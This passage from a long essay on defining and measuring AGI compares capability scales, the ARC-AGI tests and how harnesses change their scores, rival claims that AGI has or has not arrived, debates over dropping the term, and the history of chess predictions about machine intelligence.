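More than half of the 30-point rise came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, the weakness Dwarkesh Patel complained about.

GPT-5's total depends on the choice to weight the ten abilities equally. If storing memories counted for 30 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70 equally, the total would fall from 57 to about 44. If a system were only as general as its weakest ability, GPT-5 would score 0. The ten separate scores are therefore more informative than their sum. Hendrycks and his co-authors also warn that a system could reach 90% while suffering from a kind of amnesia.

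Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory, if it ran in a harness that let it act as an agent. He doubted it would reach human level on every ability. He also guessed that a score of 100 would still not be enough for AGI, because some of the missing abilities are hard to benchmark.

Google DeepMind published a similar list in March 2026, again with Legg as a co-author. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, gives DeepMind's ten faculties as perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Both groups of specialists started from human psychology, but the Hendrycks list has no separate heading for attention, metacognition or social cognition, and DeepMind's has none for speed or mathematics.

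DeepMind's researchers compare a system with ordinary people on each faculty. They found that the leading models of the time surpassed most people at mathematics and factual recall but fell behind at learning from new experience and reading social situations. DeepMind also offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties it thought most lacked them, which amounted to admitting that the framework could not yet be used in full.

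Huxiu complains that the people who set such standards also build the systems that must meet them. The complaint applies to DeepMind, whose parent company sells AI models, but less to Hendrycks, whose non-profit studies the risks of AI.

### Chollet's definition and the ARC tests

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist François Chollet argued against measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a given task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence instead as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew beforehand and how much experience it had. Suppose two programs play a new card game equally well, one after 20 practice games and the other after 20 million. If neither started with more relevant knowledge, Chollet would call the first much more intelligent,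 although they would score the same on a test of skill.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In the first ARC-AGI test, from 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule, such as loose squares falling until they hit a wall, and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need only basic ideas that small children have, such as objects and counting. According to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every one.

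AI systems scored poorly on ARC-AGI for five years. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported a score of 75.7% for a preview of OpenAI's o3 model, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize called this a surprising step up in the ability to adapt to new tasks. OpenAI had trained the preview on the public practice puzzles, and the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model.

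ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles of the same kind. Between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and the foundation kept only the puzzles that at least two people solved. The released version of o3 scored about 3%. The best of 1,455 teams in that year's competition reached 24%, though under tight limits on computing. By 24 July 2026, about sixteen months after the test's release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize's *Results* gives 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 on 17 November.

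In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Henry, Wexler and colleagues replaced the puzzles with turn-based games that come without instructions. The foundation had about 500 members of the public play the games to measure how many actions people need. A system's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with these players, so it gets little credit for winning by prolonged trial and error.

A score of 100% is a higher standard than it sounds because, although people can solve every environment, not every person solves every one or does so efficiently. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

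When the test came out, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported, every leading model scored below 1%. The record since then has been:

| Date in 2026 | System | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | All leading models | Standard | Below 1% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
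| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider's | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | Not stated | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Not stated | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Not stated | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | Not stated | 100.00% |

The autumn scores are so close to Astra's higher figure that they probably also come from the providers' own harnesses. Astra's result was not a fluke, since models from Google and Anthropic reached almost the same level within ten weeks.

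Some smaller models still do far worse on ARC-AGI-3 than on ARC-AGI-2. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. For these two models, success at the grid puzzles was a poor guide to general skill at learning. ARC-AGI-3 no longer separates the best systems from one another, but it still clearly separates them from the rest.

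### What the two harnesses change

The 37 points between Astra's two scores come from a difference in what the model can remember. With the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model writes notes of its own choosing after each move but loses the private reasoning that led to the move. OpenAI reports that the version it examined in July also dropped the oldest part of a game's record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model had to work out much of the game again at every turn.

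The provider's harness, which the foundation calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's private reasoning. When the record grows too long, the model summarises it, a step called compaction. OpenAI uses both features in ChatGPT. In July it found that they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

Astra's score depended more on memory than on reasoning effort, a setting that lets users choose how much OpenAI's model reasons before it acts. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the provider's harness and reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than with the standard harness at maximum effort. On the standard harness, it also scored higher with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%), possibly because a model that does little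 private reasoning has less of it to lose between moves.

Press reports often compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large gain for two models released in the same year.

The right figure depends on the question. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation told reporters that it uses a standard setup without any company's special settings so that comparisons are fair. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI replies that a test should match how people use a model. OpenAI has the better argument if the question is whether a machine can learn an unfamiliar game, because a human player remembers her plan from one move to the next and would probably play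 badly too if she forgot it every time. The standard setup is better for finding out which company's model needs the least help.

### Why a perfect score is not proof

The foundation gives two reasons for not treating Astra's result as proof of AGI. The test's games are small and closed, with fixed rules and a definite way to win, whereas the real world is complicated and open-ended. The foundation also said when it launched the test that saturating it would not prove AGI, so this restriction predates Astra's result.

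ARC Prize made a larger claim for the games in its earlier *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which describes them as a lowest common denominator of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, and says that real-world tasks make the same demands. The two statements are compatible if the games test something necessary for general intelligence but not sufficient for it. A system that cannot learn a simple game will probably struggle in an unfamiliar office, though learning the game doesn't guarantee that it will cope there.

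Chollet's own definition gives another reason for caution. It takes into account all of a system's previous knowledge and experience, but the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only the actions a system takes within a game. The score leaves out everything Astra learned in training, which included far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The foundation tries to keep that training from giving an advantage by designing games that resemble nothing in the training data, but nobody outside OpenAI can check how well this worked. Astra's efficiency within the games therefore does not answer Joscha Bach's complaint about learning from the entire internet.

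Astra was more efficient than people in the number of actions it used, but much less efficient in cost. The foundation paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra's run at 99.9% cost $18,817, enough to pay people to attempt about 1,470 games, many more than the set contains.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage took another approach. At the end of 2024 they agreed on ten tasks and bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. In shortened form, the tasks are:

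- watch a new film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, and summarise it without inventing anything
- read a new novel and answer questions about plot, character and motive that go beyond the literal text
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious fabrications
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
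- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help
- write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, with little or no human help
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help
- turn any proof from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

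The list combines tasks that most teenagers can do with tasks that almost nobody can. Three of the ten require work at the level of a major prize, and a system must do at least one of those to reach the required eight, so very few people would pass. Marcus and Brundage wanted strong evidence of generality, and a strict requirement suits that purpose, but a system that failed could still have the breadth of an ordinary person. Several tasks also need human judges, since no program can decide whether a screenplay deserves an Oscar.

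The bet between the two men specifies a date and a number, so it will have a clear winner. Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is fairly direct evidence about the video-game task, although the test's games are much simpler than commercial ones.

A week after Astra's launch, AGI Society assessed the model against a much longer list of proposed tests, including these ten tasks, Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test and Wozniak's coffee test. It started from the finding that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. The table has evidence only from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. Nobody had tested Astra on several of the other listed abilities.

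The available results were uneven enough that a reader could support almost any verdict by choosing among them. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest problems of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, in which a model operates a computer. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench and, with tools, 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many subjects.

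AGI Society also separates Astra's achievements from those of OpenAI's other systems. That month OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped convert it into a form a computer could check. The proof is evidence about OpenAI's research, but it cannot count towards Astra's score on a test of what a single system can do.

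### Replacing a test that machines have passed

The main objection to defining AGI by tests is that the people who write them keep finding that a pass was not enough, so a critic can fairly ask whether any result would satisfy them. Chollet and his colleagues have replaced their test twice and are now considering what should follow ARC-AGI-3. The candidates include recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving AI systems) and open-ended invention.

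The usual reply is that people routinely replace measuring instruments. If every pupil gets full marks on an arithmetic paper, the school sets a harder one because the old paper no longer shows who needs help. The school still accepts that the pupils have learned arithmetic. Similarly, the foundation still treats Astra's result as a real advance while it looks for a test that Astra might fail.

This reply works for a test that measures ability, but less well for one that defines AGI, because a definition has to say when a system qualifies. Chollet proposed in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. One such task is enough to show that a system falls short. Showing that a system qualifies is very hard, because a failure to think of another task might only mean that the test designers have run out of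 ideas.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, criticises tests whose questions are fixed in advance. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) writes that companies end up tuning their models to published tests, at least indirectly, and that any fixed set of questions covers only a small part of intelligence. Keeping the questions secret, as the ARC Prize Foundation does with most of its games, reduces the tuning but does not make the test cover more. Ng proposes that a judge design several days of work for the machine and keep the plan secret. The judge might train it as a call-centre operator and then have it take calls, giving it feedback along the way. To pass, the machine must do the work as well as a skilled human with the same computer and internet connection.

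Ng's proposal makes the test more like Nilsson's employment test but gives up some of the advantages of a fixed benchmark. Two judges would design different weeks of work, so their results would be hard to compare, and a judge who wanted the machine to fail could look for a job it did badly. A competition with many judges and human controls would reduce both problems, but it would cost far more than running a set of games.

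## Two further views: AGI is already here, and the term should be dropped

Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, but they named no standard for it. Seven months earlier, the academics Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks had made the same claim in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. They argued that the best language models are already AGI if judged the way people judge one another. Other writers think no standard would make the term worth keeping.

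### The argument in Nature

Chen and his colleagues, who work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, begin with a common definition of general intelligence: "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but that people recognise clear cases without one. Humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator does not. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

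1. Individual humans have general intelligence.
2. People conclude this about one another from conversation, behaviour and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head.
3. Intelligence depends on what a system can do, so a system doesn't need a human brain to have it.
4. The best language models do the things that lead us to call a person intelligent, and often do them better.
5. These models therefore have general intelligence.

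Johnson, writing for the University of California, lists four demands that they reject. A system need not be perfect, since few people know even their own field perfectly. It need not master every subject, work the way a human brain works, or surpass humans. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence *is* here*, a sympathetic response, points out a related problem: the usual definition does not specify which human the machine has to match. No human would qualify if the standard were the best expert in every field at once.

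Chen and his colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation, roughly what the Turing test measures. In a study from March 2025, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real people. The second tier is expert performance, which includes gold-medal results at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and his colleagues hold that the models have reached the first two tiers and that few humans reach the third.

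Chen and his colleagues answer several objections by pointing to people or imagined beings with the same limitation. Models state falsehoods confidently, but people have false memories. Models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking's intelligence did not depend on his ability to move. Models usually act only when someone asks them to, but so did the Oracle of Delphi, if we imagine it as a system that answered questions correctly. Models need far more examples than children do, but a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a year. Their reply about the Oracle implies that a system that only answered questions could be AGI, which conflicts with the requirement in OpenAI's charter that AGI be "highly autonomous".

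Some of these replies fit poorly with their original definition of AGI. Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, pointed out that they first define AGI by the cognitive tasks humans do but later say that requiring tasks that involve the body is a human-centred bias. If controlling a hand is a cognitive task, their definition seems to require it.

A more serious problem is that their rule against asking more of machines than of people does not excuse everything the models lack. It rules out demanding a Nobel Prize, but it still allows the complaint that a model forgets, because ordinary people remember what they learned last week. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories on the ten-ability scale of Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors. Johnson says that Chen and his colleagues count "instant learning" among the excessive demands that industry makes. Dwarkesh Patel, however, wants a system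 that learns an employer's preferences over several months, about as long as a new employee takes.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued in October 2023 that AGI was already here, because much weaker models had achieved its most important parts. Downes, who thinks their argument has merit, lists four reasons they gave for people's reluctance to agree: doubts about how to measure AGI, loyalty to another theory of AI, a belief that humans are special, and worry about the economic consequences. He thinks only the doubts about measurement are a good objection. Marcus, in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, disputes their claim that the models were competent at almost any measurable task that people can put into words. The models still invented facts when they wrote biographies, and made illegal moves when they tried to play chess like a grandmaster.

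Others who say AGI has arrived set a lower bar than Chen or add a qualification. The investment firm Sequoia defined AGI in early 2026 as "the ability to figure things out", a definition broad enough that some animals might meet it. Briggs criticizes the phrase at length in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*. Duraisamy claims only that a "jagged" form of AGI exists, which performs at expert level on many cognitive tasks and fails at others. This claim is easier to defend than the one in *Nature* because it does not require the models to do almost everything. He thinks AGI without that qualification is not far off.

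### Whether behaviour is enough

The philosopher Edward Feser, in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), rejects any inference from behaviour to intelligence. He argues that the definition Chen and his colleagues use is circular if "cognitive" tasks are simply tasks that need intelligence. He also thinks it is too broad. Defining gold as a yellow metal would make pyrite count as gold, and a definition that mentions only performance will likewise admit a system that imitates intelligence. Feser thinks intelligence consists of forming abstract concepts, joining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. In his view, skill at mathematics or language normally follows from these abilities but does not itself constitute intelligence.

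Feser also thinks we already know that AI is an imitation. We know that stage magicians use sleight of hand, so we don't have to consider whether a very good trick might be real magic. Likewise, he argues, a computer program responds to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning, so more data or a better algorithm can make the imitation more convincing but cannot turn it into understanding.

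Feser assumes what he needs to show when he makes the comparison with magicians. We can tell that sleight of hand isn't magic because we know how it works and what magic would have to be. Nobody knows how a brain produces understanding, so nobody can check that what a computer does is different in kind. Brain cells, like computers, respond to physical signals. One of Feser's readers asked how children come to grasp meanings when only sounds, sights and other people's behaviour reach them. Anyone who thinks the mind is wholly physical has little reason to accept the comparison.

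Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, makes a similar point without relying on a theory of meaning. In a comment at Daily Nous, he imagines a look-up table that contains a good reply to everything a person could type. The table would pass any written test, but nobody would call it intelligent. He acknowledges that it might have to be larger than the visible universe, but the example still shows that good answers do not logically guarantee intelligence.

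Maudlin adds that when we judge a stranger to be intelligent, we also know that she is human and presumably thinks much as we do. He compares this to recognising fruit in a grocery shop, where a glance is usually enough, but not if the shopper knows that many people have been making convincing fakes. Chen and his colleagues consider it biased to require more evidence from a machine than from a person, but Maudlin's point is a good reason to do so. It doesn't establish how much more evidence is needed, and Chen and his colleagues claim only that the evidence accumulates, not that any one test is proof.

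*Nature* later printed a letter by the researcher Alfredo Vannacci about the same asymmetry. In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we know how language models work because engineers built them to predict the next piece of text, and that this mechanism explains their behaviour without any need to invoke intelligence. He holds that establishing AGI would require showing behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully explain.

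This condition is too strict, because no machine could meet it. A machine's mechanism explains everything it does, whether or not the machine is intelligent. If neuroscientists explained the brain completely, humans would fail too. Knowing what engineers trained a model to do also doesn't explain how the model does it. Similarly, evolution favoured brains that helped animals to reproduce, but that doesn't explain how a person solves an equation. Bergen, the linguist among the four, says that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

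Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a more testable objection in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of a reply they published in *Nature*. They describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news outlets under the same conditions. The final ratings often agreed, so a test that counted only those would have missed an important difference. When the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident answers.

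Unlike Feser's argument, this one implies that models will fail in ways an employer could notice. Better models could therefore prove it wrong, and some of its evidence is already dated. Quattrociocchi and his colleagues discounted proofs of minor open problems in mathematics as recombinations of known techniques, but in September 2026 OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. No result could refute Feser's position, which makes it irrelevant to a work-based definition. A machine that did everyone's job would have the same effect on wages whether it understood the work or only imitated understanding.

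### Marcus's charge that companies lowered the bar

Marcus also complains that people have weakened the definition of AGI, especially by putting it in economic terms. In May 2023 he proposed that AGI must be "flexible and general", and at least about as resourceful and reliable as a human mind. He reports that Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, who popularised the term, approved this wording. He says OpenAI used a similar definition in February 2023, and that there has been "a lot of mission creep ever since". His examples are the definition in OpenAI's charter and the profit threshold in its agreement with Microsoft.

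| Date | Who | What AGI requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Mark Gubrud | Rivalling the brain, reasoning with general knowledge, and being usable in almost any industrial or military operation |
| 2000s | Goertzel | Some self-understanding and self-control, solving varied problems, and learning to solve new ones |
| April 2018 | OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work |
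| February 2023 | OpenAI | Being "generally smarter than humans" |
| May 2023 | Marcus | Being as flexible, resourceful and reliable as humans |
| 2023, reported in December 2024 | Microsoft and OpenAI | Being able to generate about $100 billion in profits |

METR dates the charter to April 2018, almost five years before the wording that Marcus treats as OpenAI's original position, so the charter cannot be an example of mission creep since 2023. OpenAI seems to have used an economic definition and a cognitive one at the same time. Work was also part of the idea from the beginning, since Gubrud's 1997 definition mentioned industrial operations, although it also required general reasoning.

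The charge has more support over a longer period. Goertzel's definition, quoted in *agi (disambiguation)*, is about self-understanding and learning and does not mention economic value. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* adds to the narrowing that Melanie Mitchell described a further step, from anything a person can do at a computer to only the economically valuable part. The charge is strongest against the profit threshold. Marcus remarks that the iPhone achieved AGI long ago by that standard.

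Switching to an economic definition does not always lower the bar, however. Marcus's best argument that it does is that a company could automate every job with a separate narrow system for each, and none of those systems would be general. But the charter requires better-than-human performance, while his own definition requires only comparable performance. Johnson reports that Chen and his colleagues instead blame industry's interest in profit for demands that are too high, such as perfect reliability.

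In 2026, the economic standard has been harder to meet than the cognitive one. Chen and his colleagues think existing models already pass their cognitive standard, while Patel says GPT-6 cannot do his video editor's job. Companies therefore didn't necessarily make AGI easier to reach when they switched from cognitive to economic definitions, even though the profit threshold dropped the requirement of generality.

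Marcus's side also uses economic evidence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a finding that few firms earn meaningful returns from it. They consider this hard to reconcile with the claim that AGI is already here. But if AGI is a matter of cognition, as they insist, it could exist for years before firms learned to use it.

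### No threshold with sudden effects

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this delay makes AGI a poor thing to plan around. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology in May 2025, they contrast it with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project's scientists could not have doubted whether they had succeeded, because a successful bomb explodes, and the bomb affected the war almost at once. With AGI, Narayanan and Kapoor expect that no particular level of ability will stand out from the levels just below it, and that the economy will not change suddenly when a system reaches one.

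Their main evidence is historical. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to spread through the economy, because companies had to develop useful products, train their staff and reorganise, and governments had to write new rules. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%. That period was remarkable because growth continued for decades.

They also think the charter's definition is more about the world than about a machine. Whether an AI system can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, so no laboratory test can settle the question. If AGI means a system that transforms the economy, people will only be able to identify it long after its release.

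The historical comparison is weaker for a machine that can learn a job. A factory owner who bought an electric motor had to rearrange the factory around it. A system that learned the work as a new employee does would need much less rearrangement, so it could spread much faster, though licensing laws would still slow it down. AI as Normal Technology is "extremely skeptical" of such drop-in replacements for workers. The argument therefore depends on the same question about learning on the job that divides Patel from his critics.

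Narayanan and Kapoor allow for one possible exception. If AI systems could improve AI without limit, progress might become sudden. They doubt this will happen but want early warning of it. They point out that a definition of AGI would not provide that warning, because a system could be AGI and still be far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without being AGI.

They go too far in saying that a company's declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses. When they wrote this, a declaration by OpenAI could still have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. But this was a contract term, and the two companies removed it in April 2026 without any change in what a machine could do, which supports the broader point.

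### Who gains from a vague term

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender object to the term for political reasons. They argue in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that its definitions mostly suit the finances of the organisations that say they are building it, and that its vagueness lets them promise almost anything. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has said that nobody need worry about the emissions of AI systems because AGI will solve climate change. At the announcement of Stargate, a huge data-centre spending programme, in January 2025, the investor Masayoshi Son stood beside President Trump and predicted AGI "very, very soon". Hanna and Bender think such promises helped to motivate a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the House of Representatives had passed.

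A precise definition would make these promises easier to check. If Schmidt had said which abilities AGI would have, engineers could ask whether and by when those abilities would cut emissions. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) calls the companies' definitions political instruments. OpenAI's wording emphasizes economically valuable work, while Google's emphasizes cognitive tasks, and each company's choice influences what outsiders measure.

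This argument gives good reason to distrust a seller's announcement, but less reason to abandon the term. People with nothing to sell use it too, and critics such as Marcus use it to hold companies to a standard. Hanna and Bender also describe ChatGPT as proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words. ChatGPT does produce its output that way, but people use the output to write programs, translate letters and check proofs. Someone who thinks the companies have oversold these systems can still want a word for how broad the systems' abilities have become.

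### Whether humans are general

Chen and his colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence, and set aside the view that nobody does. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) defend that view in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. One of them is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. They argue that evolution made humans good at what mattered for survival, and that we seem general to ourselves only because we cannot perceive what we cannot do. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, loses to programs that are not particularly hard to write. Bats find their way by echoes, which people do badly or not at all.

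Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and his colleagues reply that real brains have little of any of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Suppose a problem consists of learning which answer, yes or no, goes with each possible setting of 100 switches. There are 2^100 settings, or about 10^30. Most of the possible rules for assigning answers follow no pattern, so the only way to know such a rule is to store the answer for every setting, which no human or computer could do. If "general" means able to learn every possible rule, nothing will ever be general, and Goldfeder and his colleagues are right to call the goal infeasible.

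But hardly anyone who talks about AGI means this. The word "general" distinguishes a general hospital from an eye clinic, even though the hospital doesn't treat every illness. In AGI, "general" can similarly mean able to deal with most problems people actually face, nearly all of which have some pattern. Goldfeder and his colleagues call this use inconsistent because it calls a human range of abilities general. Their complaint about the word is fair, but it doesn't show that the range is unimportant or impossible to measure.

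In place of AGI, they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new tasks. They expect specialised systems to do best, and argue that different AIs should fold proteins and fold laundry.

Their measure, like any test of AGI, depends on a list of tasks. Suppose one system learns a board game in 1 hour and a cooking task in 100, while another takes 10 hours for each. If the two tasks count equally, the second system is much faster, with an average of 10 hours against 50.5. If games make up 95% of the list, the first is faster, with an average of about 6 hours. Goldfeder and his colleagues limit the list to useful tasks but don't define "useful". They acknowledge that their proposal resembles François Chollet's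 definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. They would drop the name AGI but, like Chollet and Patel, still require that a system be able to learn.

*Turing cycles* (2026), another reply to the comment in *Nature*, draws a more modest conclusion. It argues that human-level intelligence is a tangle of related skills, so AI can have it in one sense and not in another.

### Irving's drive to the Bay Area

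Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, would replace the term with more specific ones. She says people use "AGI" either to predict that everything will change at some point or to say that AI still has a long way to go. She advises anyone predicting a great change to name the milestone that will set it off and explain why. The milestones she suggests include fully automated AI research and AI that is as adaptable as a human.

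Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, answered with a comparison to driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. A vague destination is enough to set a direction from far away. A driver leaving New York doesn't need to decide whether Santa Cruz is part of the Bay Area, because she has to head west either way. The borders affect her route only when she gets close, and that is when the passengers have a reason to argue about them.

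Irving's comparison describes the history of the term fairly well. When the best-known AI system was a chess program, every definition of AGI required more breadth, and researchers could agree on that without agreeing on a threshold. By 2026, the same model counts as AGI under some definitions and not under others. The comparison explains why the disputes have grown, and it doesn't imply that the term was always meaningless. It also fits Toner's advice, since a driver who reaches California needs a street address.

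The comparison does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that much happens when AGI is reached. Growing disputes over the term are not proof that AGI is close, since people also argue more about a word when investments and contracts depend on it. A car is also at a single distance from the border, whereas an AI system can be far past the human level in mathematics and far short of it in remembering last week's work.

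## Chess, theorem proving and art: claims before and reactions after

In November 1957 Herbert Simon read a paper, written with Allen Newell, which predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics thought had considerable aesthetic value. Machines have since done the first two and arguably the third, though each took much longer than ten years.

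When people deny that such achievements show intelligence, AI researchers often accuse them of repeatedly moving the criterion. The accusation is fair if the same person said an achievement would show intelligence and took this back once a machine managed it, but not if one person made the claim beforehand and another, who had never agreed with it, rejected it afterward.

### Chess

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in his 1950 paper on programming a computer to play chess that people generally thought skilful play required thinking. A machine that played well would therefore force them either to accept that machines can think or to narrow what they meant by thinking. In 1958, Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw went further, writing that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".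 They expected a good program to choose which continuations to examine, as people do, because chess has far too many to examine them all.

The most specific prediction came from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He wrote that programs might one day beat anyone at chess, but "they will not be exclusively chess players". They would be generally intelligent and as temperamental as people, and one might decline a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

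Deep Blue won its match against Garry Kasparov in May 1997 by 3½ games to 2½. It chose its moves by looking ahead. A program that does this considers each of its legal moves, each possible reply, and so on to some depth, and then scores the final positions. It works backwards from the scores, assuming the opponent will always pick the reply worst for the program. Suppose it can play move A or move B. The opponent's replies to A lead to positions worth +1 and +2, so A is worth +1. The replies to B lead to positions worth −1 and +5, so B is worth −1. The program plays A, even though B could lead to the highest score.

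A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking six half-moves ahead (three for each side) means about 1.8 billion final positions. Deep Blue reduced the work with a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning. In the example, once the program has calculated that A is worth +1 and that one reply to B leads to −1, it can skip the other replies to B, because B can no longer be the better move. If the program examines the moves in the best order, pruning cuts the 1.8 billion positions to about 86,000 without changing the move it chooses.

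Deep Blue relied on speed and chess knowledge. Its designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, report in *Deep Blue* (2002) that its 480 special chips let it examine 100 to 200 million positions a second. It scored positions using about 8,000 features and searched forcing lines much deeper than quiet ones. Grandmasters helped prepare its opening moves.

Deep Blue could only play chess, and one of its designers had to sit opposite Kasparov and move the pieces. Its victory over the world champion refuted Hofstadter's prediction that a program able to beat anyone at chess would also be able to do other things, such as discuss poetry.

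Hofstadter had already given up the prediction in February 1996, when an earlier version of Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov but lost the match. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, he said, but "you can bypass deep thinking in playing chess", much as an aircraft flies without flapping its wings. Hofstadter stopped treating mastery of chess as a sign of general intelligence, and in that sense he moved a criterion. But his idea of general intelligence stayed the same, and Deep Blue had none of the wider interests he had described in 1979.

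Kasparov's judgement of Deep Blue changed too. In 1996 he wrote that he had sensed a new kind of intelligence while playing it. In his 2017 book *Deep Thinking* he called it intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is. He seems to have moved from judging it by its moves to judging it by how it chose them.

Other reactions came from people who had always held different standards. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, had valued chess as a way to study how thinking works, as geneticists study fruit flies. In 1997 he complained that the field had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for races. The computer scientist Drew McDermott used nearly the same comparison as Hofstadter to argue the opposite. He wrote that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane really flies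 because it doesn't flap its wings.

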